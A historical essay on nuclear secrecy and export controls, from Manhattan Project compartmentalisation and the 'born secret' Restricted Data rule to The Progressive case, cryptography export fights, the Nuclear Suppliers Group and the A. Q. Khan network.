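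Groves applied the rule to factories as well as laboratories. His staff divided up blueprints and spread orders for raw materials over many suppliers so that nobody outside could work out their purpose. *Loose Talk* (Shapin 2021), a review of Wellerstein's book, reports his guess that about 1 per cent of the project's employees knew before Hiroshima that they were helping to build an atomic weapon. Fear of spies was only part of the reason for this secrecy. Groves testified in 1954 that his leading scientists would have neglected their own jobs if he had let them see the whole project, because too much of it was interesting. The project's leaders also feared that members of Congress who knew about it might cut off the money. Near the end, seven members officially knew about the bomb, though Vice-President Truman did not.

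Oppenheimer obtained an exception for Los Alamos that let scientists talk across specialities, which he told Groves was necessary for technical progress. He set up regular colloquia where the heads of the research divisions shared problems and results. This let the laboratory solve its design problems faster, but it also meant that a spy inside the laboratory had more information to pass on.

Elsewhere the rule probably slowed the work. Szilard told the Senate in 1945 that it had kept American scientists from realising in the autumn of 1940 that they could separate enough uranium-235 for a bomb. Without the rule, he said, the United States would probably have had bombs before the invasion of Europe. That date is speculation, and Szilard had come to detest the rule. But British scientists, who did talk to one another, concluded in 1941 that enough uranium-235 could be separated for a bomb.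 The chairman of the American uranium committee then failed to pass their report on to his colleagues, and the American programme sped up only after a British visitor persuaded Bush and others in person.

Szilard's other example is weaker. The Army did not use a Navy method of enriching uranium until 1944, after two scientists, by Szilard's account, broke the rules to tell Oppenheimer about it. But Groves had known about the Navy's pilot plant since December 1942, so ignorance cannot fully explain the delay.

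### The Smyth Report

Days after Hiroshima, the US government published a history of the Manhattan Project by the Princeton physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth. It explained how the Army had organised the work, the physics of chain reactions, the main ways of making fissile material and, in bare outline, how a bomb is put together. It had sold more than 103,000 copies by the end of 1946. Soviet scientists read it closely in translation, and some American scientists first learned from it what their colleagues in other divisions had been doing.

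Many senior people opposed publication. Officials went ahead because they judged that everything in the report was already common knowledge among specialists, would come out soon anyway, or was not essential to a country that wanted a bomb. The report also established what scientists could discuss, and everybody could infer that the government regarded what it had left out as secret.

That boundary did not hold for long. In the autumn of 1945, nine physicists at the University of Pennsylvania held seminars to work out what they could from the report. According to Physics Today's *Openness and secrecy* (2012), they went beyond it wherever their own knowledge allowed, and by early 1946 they had compiled a volume for publication.

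### Restricted Data

Vannevar Bush wrote to Truman in September 1945 that the secret of the bomb lay mainly in the details of its construction and manufacture, and that the United States could not keep the underlying science from the Soviet Union without also keeping it from most American scientists. Oppenheimer wanted to control materials instead of knowledge. The 1946 Atomic Energy Act gave the government ownership of fissile material. Its first draft left basic science free and restricted only related technical information, but Congress found it hard to separate the two.

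News of a Soviet spy ring in Canada broke while the committee was at work. According to Wilson (2021), in *The conundrums of atomic secrecy*, Groves had leaked it, and the strict category that Congress adopted might never have existed without the leak.

The category is called Restricted Data. In the 1954 version of the act, still the basis of the system, it covers "all data concerning" the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (essentially plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy. Data that officials have removed from the category are excluded. Information qualifies by its subject alone, regardless of who discovered it, where, or with whose money, and no official has to mark a document first. Lawyers and officials therefore call such information "born secret" or "born classified", although neither phrase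 is in the act. In principle, a person could work out such information at home and need a clearance to possess it.

Ordinary American secrets work the other way round, under executive orders, which are instructions from the president to the government.

| | Restricted Data | Secrets under an executive order |
|---|---|---|
| Basis | An act of Congress | A president's order, which a later president can replace |
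| How information becomes secret | Automatically, if it fits the definition | An authorised official decides that it fits |
| Whose information | Anyone's | In general, information the government owns or controls |
| How it becomes public | Officials must decide to release it | Officials decide to release it, or a time limit runs out, with exemptions |

Data can leave the category in three ways. First, officials can declassify them. The 1946 act allowed this only if publication would not harm national defence and security. The 1954 act sets a looser test, that publication carries no "undue risk", and requires officials to keep reviewing what they could release. Second, if the data mainly concern the military use of weapons, such as where the forces keep them, the energy and defence departments can jointly move them into a category called Formerly Restricted Data. Despite the name, this information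 is still secret, but military personnel can see it with an ordinary clearance. Third, information about other countries' programmes can become an ordinary intelligence secret if the head of the CIA agrees.

The born-secret rule has an exception for new methods of separating isotopes. Researchers may work on most of them openly until a method shows a reasonable prospect of producing useful amounts of material, at which point information about it becomes classified.

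In 1946 the rule mostly matched existing practice, because nearly all American nuclear knowledge came from government laboratories and plants. It became much more demanding after 1954, when private firms entered the field. The government has gone to court only once to enforce the rule against a private party that refused to comply. It sued the magazine The Progressive in 1979 and later dropped the case.

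### What the spies passed on

The most damaging wartime leaks came from Los Alamos. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who had come with the British team, gave the Soviet Union extensive information on the design of the plutonium bomb. Theodore Hall, an American physicist who was 19 when he first approached the Soviets, independently described the same design, and David Greenglass, an Army machinist, passed on sketches of parts. Fuchs confessed in 1950. American codebreakers identified Hall, but the government never charged him. Most of the spies acted from political conviction, as *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* notes, and the project needed scientists too badly to be selective about whom it recruited.

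Soviet intelligence had several independent sources and could compare their accounts. Wellerstein told D'Agostino (2021) that Soviet scientists used Fuchs's data to coordinate their research, check their own results and know what they were aiming for, rather than as a blueprint. The bomb they tested in August 1949 still followed the American design closely, because Soviet leaders wanted a design they knew would work.

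David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) estimates that without espionage the Soviet Union would have had a bomb in 1951 or 1952, which implies that spying saved roughly two years. The Soviet record supports this estimate. In 1951 the Soviet Union tested a lighter and more powerful bomb of its own design. Its nuclear physics was already as advanced as any other country's in 1939 and 1940, according to a RAND study of Soviet papers from those years, described in Time's *Russian Manhattan Project*. Stolen designs also could not make up for the Soviet shortage of uranium after the war.

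Any such estimate needs a wide margin of error. Ord (2022), who studied the bomb's development for lessons about later technologies, warns that the process might not turn out the same way twice. A difference of two years can also matter a great deal. The Korean War began ten months after the Soviet test, and some historians think that having the bomb made Stalin more willing to approve the war.

### The Nth Country Experiment

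In 1964 the weapons laboratory at Livermore in California tested how much protection secrecy still gave against a country starting from nothing. It hired physicists with new doctorates and no weapons experience, and asked them to design a nuclear explosive with a militarily significant yield, using only published literature and their own calculations. When they wanted to run an experiment, they described it in writing, and weapons scientists told them what the result would have been. Two people did most of the work, and by 1967 they had a design that the laboratory's experts judged likely to work.

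The experiment shows that by the mid-1960s a few capable people could solve the design problem without spies. But they did not have to obtain fissile material or build anything, and the laboratory's answers replaced real tests. Wellerstein distinguishes information that people can write down from the skill needed to use it. He told D'Agostino that a written computer virus is already the finished technology, whereas someone who had not done chemistry since school would probably die following a chemist's instructions for converting plutonium. By his account, written information seldom determined whether states that sought the bomb succeeded, and politics, cost, treaties, allies and sabotage mattered more.

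### What secrecy cost

Compartmentalisation could endanger the people who worked under it. The Y-12 enrichment plant at Oak Ridge handled highly enriched uranium dissolved in liquid, and too much of it in one place can start a chain reaction that irradiates everyone nearby. The chemist Harold Urey told the Senate in 1945 that the plant's staff learned of this danger only because a scientist from Los Alamos happened to visit. A Y-12 employee, cited by Quist, later disputed this, saying that the staff knew about the danger and had designed their equipment accordingly, and that later measurements showed it would have been safe even without the extra margin the visitor recommended. Richard Feynman, whom Los Alamos sent to advise the plant, told a more alarming story in his memoirs.

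Officials also used secrecy to protect themselves. The Atomic Energy Commission withheld information that might damage its own position, including the fact that doctors in the 1940s had experimented on patients by injecting them with plutonium without their consent, according to Harris (2021), in *How nuclear information has been hidden*. The public learned much more about the experiments after 1993, when a new energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary, began declassifying information on a large scale. At about the same time, the government disclosed that it had conducted about a fifth of its nuclear tests without ever announcing them.

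The damage to public debate is harder to measure. The US government had been considering for some time whether to build a hydrogen bomb, a weapon perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, before the public heard of it. The public found out in November 1949, when a senator mentioned the weapon on live television while arguing for more secrecy. Wellerstein thinks that secrecy helped the American arsenal grow as large as it did, because few people knew its size and many who might have objected assumed they knew too little to have an opinion. Much of the relevant information was public, but the subject's reputation discouraged people from looking for it.

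Shapin reports that the whole American classification system, of which nuclear secrets are only a part, cost almost $17 billion in 2016. Political vetting also kept capable scientists out of the weapons laboratories in the 1950s, when they were in short supply. The system still failed in ordinary ways. In 1953 the physicist John Wheeler lost a secret document about the hydrogen bomb on an overnight train, and investigators took the sleeping car apart but never found it.

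### The case for delay

Defenders of the system can concede most of this and still argue that secrecy makes a bomb slower and more expensive to build, which gives diplomacy more time even if it doesn't stop a determined state. Wellerstein, who has called nuclear secrecy "at best a form of 'security theatre'", does not think this argument is crazy, though he says that evidence for it is hard to find. He also sees why officials are reluctant to release any particular fact. The benefit is usually small, the worst case is that it helps a hostile state or a terrorist group, and nobody can take a published secret back. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a magazine that campaigned against secrecy, held back information about the hydrogen bomb in the 1950s for much the same reason. But officials make this decision many thousands of times, and even if each decision is sensible, together they keep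 a whole area of policy away from the public.

There is some evidence that secrecy delayed other countries' nuclear programmes. Withholding the carbon measurement may have slowed German scientists. If spies saved the Soviet Union about two years, tighter secrecy at Los Alamos would have gained the United States about the same. But a delay is useful only if governments act during it. The United States had a nuclear monopoly for four years and did not reach an agreement on international control.

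Wellerstein's claim that the world would be no more dangerous without any nuclear secrecy seems too strong for enrichment technology, where a good design saves years of trial and error. A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands to Pakistan in the 1970s, and they helped Pakistan build a bomb sooner, although it still had to buy many of the parts abroad.

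## Secrecy rules applied to journalists, private firms and academics

Khan copied centrifuge designs while working for a Dutch subcontractor. By then private companies in several countries were doing nuclear research of military value. The American category of Restricted Data covers such work because of its subject, but the Atomic Energy Act never expressly gave the government power over people unconnected to its nuclear programme. In 1947 the Attorney General told the Atomic Energy Commission that Congress had probably meant to cover private work, and that adding a few words to the act would remove any doubt. The commission passed his letter to Congress, which did nothing, according to a paper by the commission's historian, Richard Hewlett, printed in the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980).

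### The burned magazines

In early 1950, soon after President Truman decided to go ahead with the hydrogen bomb, Scientific American ran a series of articles about it. Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos, wrote the second one and argued that the president should reconsider. He had sent his draft to colleagues, and the Atomic Energy Commission saw a copy. The commission telegraphed the magazine to stop publication after the printers had run off 3,000 copies.

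Gerard Piel, the editor, asked which passages were the problem. The commission replied that any details could compromise national security, but then agreed to let the article appear with several sentences removed. The printers melted down the type for those sentences, and the 3,000 copies went into an incinerator. According to Scientific American's later account, by the historian Alfred McCoy, one of Piel's partners suggested burning the copies, and the commission's security officers agreed without realising how it would look.

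The commission relied on the 1946 act but never went to court, so no judge considered whether the act applied to a magazine. The commission had more power over Bethe, who was still a consultant at Los Alamos. Physics Today's *H‐Bomb Talk Restricted* (1950) reported that it had also ordered its scientists not to discuss even the unclassified technical aspects of the bomb. Piel said that some of the deleted information was already in print. Readers lost little of the argument, and Bethe's *The Hydrogen Bomb* (1950) also appeared in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that month. Piel worried that someone would leak the affair to anti-communists in Congress, so he told the New York Times, which put it on the front page, and far more people heard about the article than would otherwise have read it.

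### Private centrifuge research

A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas at very high speed. The Manhattan Project had abandoned the method, partly because its machines kept breaking down. By 1960 European engineers had made it much more practical, and several American companies wanted to work on it. The commission feared that other countries would build small, cheap plants that were easy to hide. But it could not simply turn the companies away, because the United States would then have fallen behind Western Europe, where private firms had done much of the recent research.

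It therefore sought secrecy abroad as well as at home. *The Gas Centrifuge Secret* (Burr, 2015) describes an unwritten understanding of 1960–61 between the United States, Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands to classify new centrifuge work. The commission's chairman, John McCone, doubted that it would succeed but thought it "worth trying". The West Germans had renounced nuclear weapons and worried that secret research would look military, so they insisted on confidential talks. Someone leaked the talks to a trade journal within weeks. In October 1960, front-page stories in the New York Times and the Washington Post reported that a cheaper way to make a bomb might be coming.

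A US rule of April 1961 required companies doing centrifuge research to accept the Atomic Energy Commission's security terms, even if they did not want its data. By 1964 the commission's contractors were well ahead of private industry, and it stopped sharing its results with the companies. Two groups received permission to continue in secret with their own money: General Electric with Allied Chemical, and W. R. Grace with Electro-Nucleonics. The Atomic Energy Commission (1965) told the White House that the Grace group had never seen any of the government's classified centrifuge data. The group's engineers were therefore bound to secrecy about things they had worked out for themselves.

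The commission's staff wanted a firmer legal basis for this and drafted a rule, known as Part 26, that required anyone passing on "Private Restricted Data" to get a permit. Wayne Barrett of the Justice Department objected in 1965. He thought that if Congress had intended a step as drastic as controlling private ideas, it would have said so. The act let the commission regulate data that people received through activities the commission had authorised, which suggested that it could not regulate what they discovered on their own. When the commission published a draft in 1967, the New York City Bar Association called the legal support for it "fragile" and the rule itself an unconstitutional restriction of speech. Companies were more worried about having to show their trade secrets to an agency that did not always keep them from competitors. The lawyers narrowed the definitions, but the commission's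 own staff then complained of loopholes, and the commission shelved the rule in January 1969.

*Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* reports that in the mid-to-late 1960s the Atomic Energy Commission asked four companies to stop their centrifuge research, and they complied. The companies expected to do business with the commission or under its licences for years, so they had good reason not to test its powers in court.

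It is hard to say how much the halt protected. Burr reports that by the end of 1966 only about 600 Americans had held clearances for centrifuge information, compared with 20,000 for the older diffusion method of enrichment. Such a small group is easier to control. But American secrecy did not stop Khan, and a commission task force acknowledged in 1967 that a country might make significant progress from unclassified information alone. The halt may also have contributed to American industry losing its place in the market. Urenco, a British, Dutch and German company that grew out of the European programmes, now owns the only large commercial enrichment plant operating in the United States. The US government's decision to cancel its own centrifuge plant in 1985 also contributed to this loss.

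### KMS Fusion

Late in 1969 KMS Industries, a research company in Michigan, consulted the Atomic Energy Commission about its work on laser fusion. The company wanted to heat tiny pellets of fuel with lasers until the nuclei fused, and eventually to generate electricity that way. The physics overlapped with that of the hydrogen bomb, so the company was producing Restricted Data.

With Part 26 shelved, the commission signed a contract with KMS in which the company accepted the commission's secrecy rules and received no money. The commission's lawyers had considered such contracts in 1967 and disliked them, because they thought a government should direct people, not negotiate with them. But a contract avoided the question of whether the act applied to KMS. The company continued its research, reported a fusion reaction in 1974, and came to depend on government contracts when private money ran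 short.

The history of this case is less certain than the others. Bryan Siebert, who once ran the Energy Department's classification office, told the Federation of American Scientists that officials had considered some of KMS's technology classified, and that Wikipedia's account was "inaccurate in many ways". There is no well-known leak from the company. Researchers could still publish some laser-fusion work. Wellerstein told D'Agostino that a committee of physicists from universities and weapons laboratories wrote the guide to what they could publish, and tried to leave as much of the science open as it could.

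The government continued to claim authority over private inventions. In 1972 the commission published a notice asking "any person" who had demonstrated a way of separating isotopes to report it and receive instructions. Since 1998 only the energy secretary or the deputy secretary has been allowed to classify privately generated information as Restricted Data, and must do so personally and in writing. The secretary first used this power in 2001, for parts of a laser enrichment process called SILEX that an Australian company had developed.

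### The Progressive

In 1979 The Progressive, a political monthly in Madison, Wisconsin, planned to publish an article on the hydrogen bomb by Howard Morland, a journalist and activist with little training in physics and no security clearance. Morland wanted to show that secrecy was shielding the weapons programme from public debate. He had interviewed weapons scientists and read encyclopedia articles, including one by Edward Teller, who had helped to invent the bomb. The Energy Department, which had inherited the commission's powers over secrecy, wanted parts of the article removed, but the editors refused.

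The government asked a federal court to stop publication, arguing that the article contained Restricted Data. The Atomic Energy Act forbids anyone to communicate such data if they have reason to believe that doing so will injure the United States or help a foreign country, and it allows courts to issue injunctions. The magazine replied that the information was already public, that "communicate" in the act did not mean "publish", and that the constitution protected the article.

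The main precedent was the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers printing a secret history of the Vietnam War. The justices gave different reasons, but Mary Cheh, in a law review article that the House Committee on Government Operations reprinted, reads the majority as requiring proof that publication would immediately and inevitably cause grave harm. Judge Robert Warren found only that Morland's article could help some countries get a hydrogen bomb sooner. He still granted a preliminary injunction on 26 March, because a mistake in the magazine's favour might be irreversible and contribute to nuclear war. Cheh objects that a publisher will always lose if the judge weighs the value of a few technical details against the risk of annihilation. She adds that countries without the bomb mainly lacked things other than information. That argument is good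 for most countries, but weaker for one that already had fission bombs and wanted to build a hydrogen bomb.

The injunction lasted less than six months. In September a Madison newspaper, the Press Connection, printed a letter containing essentially the same material from Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who collected public information about nuclear weapons. The injunction then served no purpose, and continuing the suit would have risked an appeals court ruling against the born-secret rule. The government dropped the suit, and The Progressive published the article in November. Wilson raises the possibility that the government had confirmed Morland's drawings were accurate by trying to suppress them.

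Because the government dropped its case against The Progressive, no appeals court decided whether the born-secret rule binds people who never had access to official secrets, or whether it justifies blocking publication in advance. Cheh thinks that "communicate" includes publishing, but that officials have no power to impose security clearances on outsiders, and that the rule probably violates the constitution if it covers private ideas. Even a ruling might not have answered the question for inventors. As the Federation of American Scientists notes, Morland had pieced together something the government had already invented and classified, while a company like KMS creates something new. Paul McCloskey, a Republican congressman, complained in 1980 that officials were silencing scientists by threatening prosecution while conceding that they would probably lose in court. He wanted Congress to settle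 the law, but it left the definition of Restricted Data essentially unchanged.

### Invention secrecy orders

The government has much clearer powers over an inventor who applies for a patent. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the Patent Office shows applications in sensitive fields to the defence agencies. If the head of an agency believes that disclosure "would be detrimental to the national security", the office must issue a secrecy order. The inventor then receives no patent and may not publish or discuss the invention without permission. An inventor can avoid this risk by publishing without applying, but then gives up the chance of a patent.

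In 1951 about 3,400 secrecy orders on inventions were in force, and from 1959 to the late 1970s the number stayed between 4,100 and 5,100. Most covered inventions by the government or its contractors. Officials called the other inventors "John Does". Inventors could claim compensation, but the House Committee on Government Operations counted only 29 claims to the Defense Department since 1945, about one for every thousand orders that the main military patent board had requested. Agencies argued that if an invention was useful only to the government and the government didn't buy it, the order had not deprived the inventor of a market. Up to 1980, no court had reviewed whether any order was justified.

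Secrecy orders on patent applications could also last longer than needed. The Air Force declassified a company's radar-absorbing tiles in 1970, partly because destroying 27,000 pounds of secret scrap was expensive, but the order on the patent application stayed in force until 1975.

### Cryptography

Until the 1970s the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, had little outside competition in cryptography, or making codes and ciphers. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published a way for two people who had never met to agree on a secret key over an open line. Three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology produced a practical system the next year. Scientific American described it and offered readers the technical paper by post. Mathematicians at GCHQ, the NSA's British counterpart,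 had found the same methods a few years earlier, but these earlier discoveries were kept secret until 1997, two decades after the methods became public.

In April 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, received a secrecy order on a patent application for a cipher device. He faced prison if he discussed his own work. The university protested publicly, and the government withdrew the order within about two months. A group of inventors in Seattle, who had designed a voice scrambler, had to wait until October for their order to be withdrawn. Admiral Bobby Ray Inman, the NSA's director, said the order against Davida had been a mistake.

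Inman still thought open research would teach foreign governments to use better ciphers and to find weaknesses in American ones. He suggested giving the NSA authority over cryptography like the Energy Department's over atomic research. Academics objected that this would put a branch of mathematics under government licence, and that banks and businesses needed good ciphers too. The American Council on Education convened a group of academics and NSA representatives to look for a compromise. In 1981 the group recommended that authors voluntarily send papers to the NSA before publication. The agency could ask for changes, but authors could refuse. Davida, a member of the group, dissented because he thought even voluntary review would discourage research.

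Many authors cooperated, and the NSA asked for few changes. But the arrangement could not stop one determined person from releasing a paper. In 1989 the NSA objected to a paper on ciphers by Ralph Merkle of Xerox, and Xerox held it back. Someone gave a copy to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet.

Export rules still applied, and under them the State Department treated strong encryption software as a weapon. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, asked in 1992 whether he could publish a cipher program he had written, and the department said he needed an arms export licence. He sued in 1995. A district judge ruled that computer source code is speech and that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint. A panel of the appeals court agreed in May 1999, but the full court withdrew that decision so it could rehear the case. The government relaxed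 the rules before the rehearing, and a judge eventually dismissed the rest of the suit. As in the Progressive case, the government's retreat left the main constitutional question unresolved.

The lawsuit and commercial pressure both contributed to the change. Companies had to weaken the encryption in software they sold abroad, usually to 40-bit keys. In 1995 a French researcher broke one of these keys in about a week with borrowed computers. Foreign customers could buy stronger encryption elsewhere. A 1999 George Washington University survey counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. American software firms were losing sales and wanted secure online shopping, so they lobbied alongside civil liberties groups. In January 2000 the Commerce Department, which by then regulated most encryption exports, allowed companies to sell strong products to most foreign buyers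 after a one-time review. Programmers could post source code publicly if they notified the government.

### Why some firms complied

The centrifuge companies and KMS depended on an agency for their licences, materials or future contracts. They also needed expensive equipment and specialised staff, so there were few of them and officials knew who they were. A cryptographer needed only a computer and could publish without asking anyone. Since a published cipher can be copied straight into a working program, one person who refused to cooperate was enough to defeat the policy.

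The United States also had the cooperation of the three other Western governments whose scientists were doing the main work on the centrifuge. It never had a comparable agreement on cryptography covering all the countries where people could write the software, and American restrictions on cryptography mainly moved sales to foreign firms.

Commercial interest could lead firms to accept secrecy or to resist it. Early centrifuge firms had no product on sale and gave up only a possible future business, whereas software companies in the 1990s had paying customers and lost money every year the rules stayed in place. The Progressive had no commercial reason to give in, since publishing what the government wanted hidden was part of its purpose. Requests and contracts therefore worked as long as recipients had more to gain from a good relationship with the government than from publication or sales.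 Officials rarely had to prove their legal powers in these cases, and when they faced Morland and Bernstein in court, they backed down before a final ruling.

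## Export controls on nuclear material and equipment

An export control requires a company to get a licence from its government before it sells certain goods abroad. The company keeps its technology and most of its trade, and the government intervenes only in exports. But a buyer refused in one country can try another, so a control achieves little unless most other supplier countries apply it too.

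### How the controls work

A firm first checks whether its product is on a control list. If it is, the firm needs a licence to export it. Under a catch-all clause, the firm also needs a licence for unlisted goods if a weapons programme may be the real customer. The firm's application names the buyer and the intended use, and officials compare it with intelligence reports and other governments' licence refusals. They may ask the buyer's government for written assurances, or visit the buyer after delivery to see how it is using the goods (an end-use check). Once goods have left the country, the remaining option is to stop the ship or aircraft carrying them (interdiction).

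Supplier countries agree on lists of controlled items and conditions for exporting them in two overlapping groups, the Zangger Committee and the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Neither group's rules are binding under international law. Each government writes them into its own legislation and decides which exports to license.

| Rule | Goods it covers | What the supplier's government requires |
|---|---|---|
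| Zangger trigger list, 1974 | Nuclear material, and equipment made specially for producing or processing fissile material | A promise of no explosive use, IAEA safeguards on the export and the material it yields, and safeguards again on any re-export |
| Suppliers Group trigger list, 1978 | Nearly the same goods, plus the related technology | Similar conditions, plus protection against theft and restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing plants; since 1992, safeguards on all the buyer's nuclear activities |
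| Suppliers Group dual-use list, 1992 | Industrial goods that also help to make fissile material or weapons | A statement of end use, and no unacceptable risk of diversion |
| Catch-all clause, 2004 | Unlisted goods | A licence if the goods are or may be for a nuclear explosive programme |

### From the trigger list to the dual-use list

The NPT forbids its members to supply states without nuclear weapons with nuclear material, or with equipment "especially designed or prepared" for making fissile material, unless safeguards apply. The treaty does not define that equipment. Between 1971 and 1974, fifteen supplier states met in Vienna under Claude Zangger, a Swiss professor, to agree on a definition and on conditions that would keep competition between them fair. The group became the Zangger Committee, which now has 39 members. Its list became known as the trigger list because exporting anything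 on it "triggers" safeguards (Zangger Committee, 2026).

In May 1974, before the committee had published its list, India exploded its first nuclear device. India had used a research reactor that Canada had agreed to provide without safeguards before the IAEA existed. The committee could not close this gap alone, because France, a major supplier, had not joined the NPT and would not take part in anything tied to it. The United States therefore invited six other suppliers, including France and the Soviet Union, to talks in London. By 1977 the group had grown to fifteen governments and agreed on guidelines, which the IAEA published the next year.

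The London group could not agree on whether a buyer should have to accept safeguards on all its nuclear activities or only on what it bought. Under the weaker rule, a country could import a reactor under inspection while it ran an uninspected plant elsewhere. Britain, Canada and the United States wanted the stronger rule, and France refused. After September 1977 the full group did not meet again for more than thirteen years.

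In *The Nuclear Suppliers Group*, Strulak (1993), who chaired the group's 1992 meeting, blames the long pause in its meetings mainly on some suppliers' commercial interests. In *Finally a functional regime*, Stewart (2025) uses British archives to show that France objected to a rule based on a treaty it considered discriminatory, and that the Carter administration turned its attention to stopping reprocessing. Stewart has better evidence for why the meetings stopped, though commercial interests may help explain why nobody tried harder to restart them.

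Pakistan benefited from the pause. As early as 1976, British officials suspected that it was buying inverters for an enrichment plant. Inverters control the speed of electric motors and have many ordinary uses, so they were not on the trigger list. Britain asked other manufacturers not to sell them to Pakistan, but the Department of Trade worried that formal controls would affect unrelated exports. Ministers did not accept a control until October 1978, six months after Pakistan had first enriched uranium. Britain then had to approach other governments one by one. Stewart thinks a working suppliers' group would probably have coordinated such controls.

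After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had exploited the same gap on a larger scale, buying uncontrolled industrial goods and using them to build equipment that was on the trigger list. The suppliers met again in The Hague in March 1991. In Warsaw in April 1992, 27 governments adopted a list of about 65 dual-use items. They also agreed to make significant new nuclear exports only to buyers that accepted safeguards on all their nuclear activities, which was easier now that France was joining the NPT.

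Members also began to tell one another when they refused a dual-use sale, and no member should approve the same sale without first consulting the one that refused. This helps stop a buyer refused by one country from going to another, at least among the 48 governments now in the group. According to the group's account, reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book's *Export Controls* (2026), almost all refusals have concerned states with unsafeguarded nuclear programmes.

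Suppliers can still waive the rules when larger interests are at stake. In 2008, after the United States had agreed to civilian nuclear cooperation with India, they exempted India from the requirement to accept safeguards on all its nuclear facilities. India had nuclear weapons and had never joined the NPT, but it had separated its civilian plants from its military ones and promised to continue its moratorium on testing. Members can also be slow to apply changes to the control lists. Slides from the Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026) show that members agree on changes every year, but may wait to apply them until an official IAEA publication appears, which happens every three years.

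### The Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a metallurgist educated in Europe, started work in May 1972 at FDO, a private engineering firm that worked as a subcontractor for the Dutch partner in the Urenco consortium. According to Laufer's *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (2005), Khan visited the enrichment plant at Almelo within a week, with his employers' consent but without clearance. In late 1974 the Dutch partner asked him to translate German centrifuge designs and left him alone with them for 16 days. By then he had already written to Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, to offer his services.

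When Khan left for Pakistan in December 1975, he took the blueprints and contact details for nearly 100 suppliers. The contacts may have been as valuable as the blueprints, because Pakistan could not make many of the parts itself. Its buyers concentrated on goods with ordinary industrial uses, which European firms could often sell without breaking any law.

In the mid-1980s Khan reportedly began to order twice as many components as Pakistan needed. His laboratory was moving to a faster centrifuge, the P-2, and had older P-1 machines and parts to spare. He made a deal with Iran around 1987, and in the 1990s his network delivered about 500 P-1 machines to Iran, along with P-2 parts. Albright and Hinderstein calculate in *Unraveling the A. Q. Khan and Future Proliferation Networks* that the 500 machines could have produced only enough weapon-grade uranium each year for about a quarter of a bomb.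 Khan also made an offer to Iraq in 1990, but Iraqi officials suspected a trap and did not take it up.

Much less is known about North Korea. It probably received centrifuge designs, a few sample machines and lists of suppliers, possibly in exchange for missile technology. Khan said in 2004 that he had acted without his government's knowledge. Many experts doubt this, partly because military officers travelled with him to North Korea.

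Libya was the Khan network's most ambitious customer. It received 20 assembled P-1 centrifuges from 1997 and ordered 10,000 P-2s in 2000, enough to produce material for roughly ten weapons a year. The network also supplied documents for a Chinese-designed bomb, and Khan reportedly earned more than $100 million from Libya alone.

A P-2 centrifuge has about 100 different components, so the Libyan order came to about a million parts. Khan's associates divided the work among at least half a dozen workshops on several continents. SCOPE, a precision-engineering firm in Malaysia, signed a $13 million contract for 25,000 aluminium components. Its representatives later said they had thought the parts were for the oil and gas industry in Dubai. Workshops in Turkey assembled motors and power supplies from parts made in Europe and elsewhere, and a South African company made equipment for handling the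 uranium gas. The goods went to Dubai under false end-user certificates and then on to Libya.

Malaysia was outside the Suppliers Group and had weak export controls, but Khan also had suppliers in Germany, Switzerland and other member states. Some companies did not know what they were making, but others had less excuse. Albright and Hinderstein report that the German vacuum-equipment maker Leybold Heraeus and its sister companies had been major suppliers to secret programmes in Iraq, Iran, South Africa and Pakistan before they reformed in the early 1990s.

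### What governments knew and what they stopped

Dutch intelligence started watching Khan soon after he joined FDO, because he was asking for technical information unrelated to his job. In 1975 his employers moved him away from enrichment, but nobody arrested him. Ruud Lubbers, then economics minister and later prime minister, said in 2005 that the CIA had asked the Dutch to let Khan go and follow him, according to Dawn's *Dutch let Khan go at CIA's request*. Laufer reports that American officials twice talked the Dutch out of arresting him.

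American intelligence learned of Pakistan's enrichment plant by 1979, and Washington cut off aid. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, the United States needed Pakistan as an ally and imposed no meaningful sanctions. In these early years governments often had the information but disagreed about what to do with it, or gave other aims priority.

Later, governments also lacked some of the information. Western intelligence services apparently didn't notice when Khan went from buying nuclear technology to selling it in the 1980s. By the early 1990s they suspected that Iran was getting Pakistani help, but they did little about it. American intelligence penetrated at least part of the network only around 2000. In October 2003, governments acting on this intelligence stopped the German-owned ship BBC China, which was carrying parts for 1,000 centrifuges to Libya. Libya gave up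 its weapons programme in December and told the IAEA what it had bought abroad. Khan confessed on television in February 2004, received a pardon and was put under house arrest.

Licensing officials contributed very little to this outcome. The shipments from Malaysia had already reached Dubai, and the BBC China would have delivered its cargo if spies had not known about it. Even then, one container of P-2 parts from the same ship reached Libya in March 2004, and Libya itself reported it. Export controls had created the need for the network, since a country that can buy a plant openly has no reason to pay middlemen, but they had not stopped it from operating.

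Prosecutors had little more success. A Dutch court convicted Khan of espionage in his absence in 1983, but he won an appeal because he had not received a proper summons. FFI's *The A.Q. Khan network*, a Norwegian defence research summary, counts about fifteen people in eight countries who faced charges under export laws, with sentences ranging from fines to seven years in prison. Pakistan prosecuted nobody. According to Arms Control Wonk (2006), a Dutch businessman escaped conviction for one sale to Pakistan because the government had not told him promptly that a catch-all clause applied.

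### Kemp's argument and the replies

R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and former State Department adviser, argues in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) that nearly every state could build a basic centrifuge of 1960s design without foreign help or controlled goods. This is possible because ordinary industry has improved almost everywhere since the 1960s. Kemp therefore thinks that better enforcement, the usual remedy for failures of export controls, would not be enough even if it were perfect.

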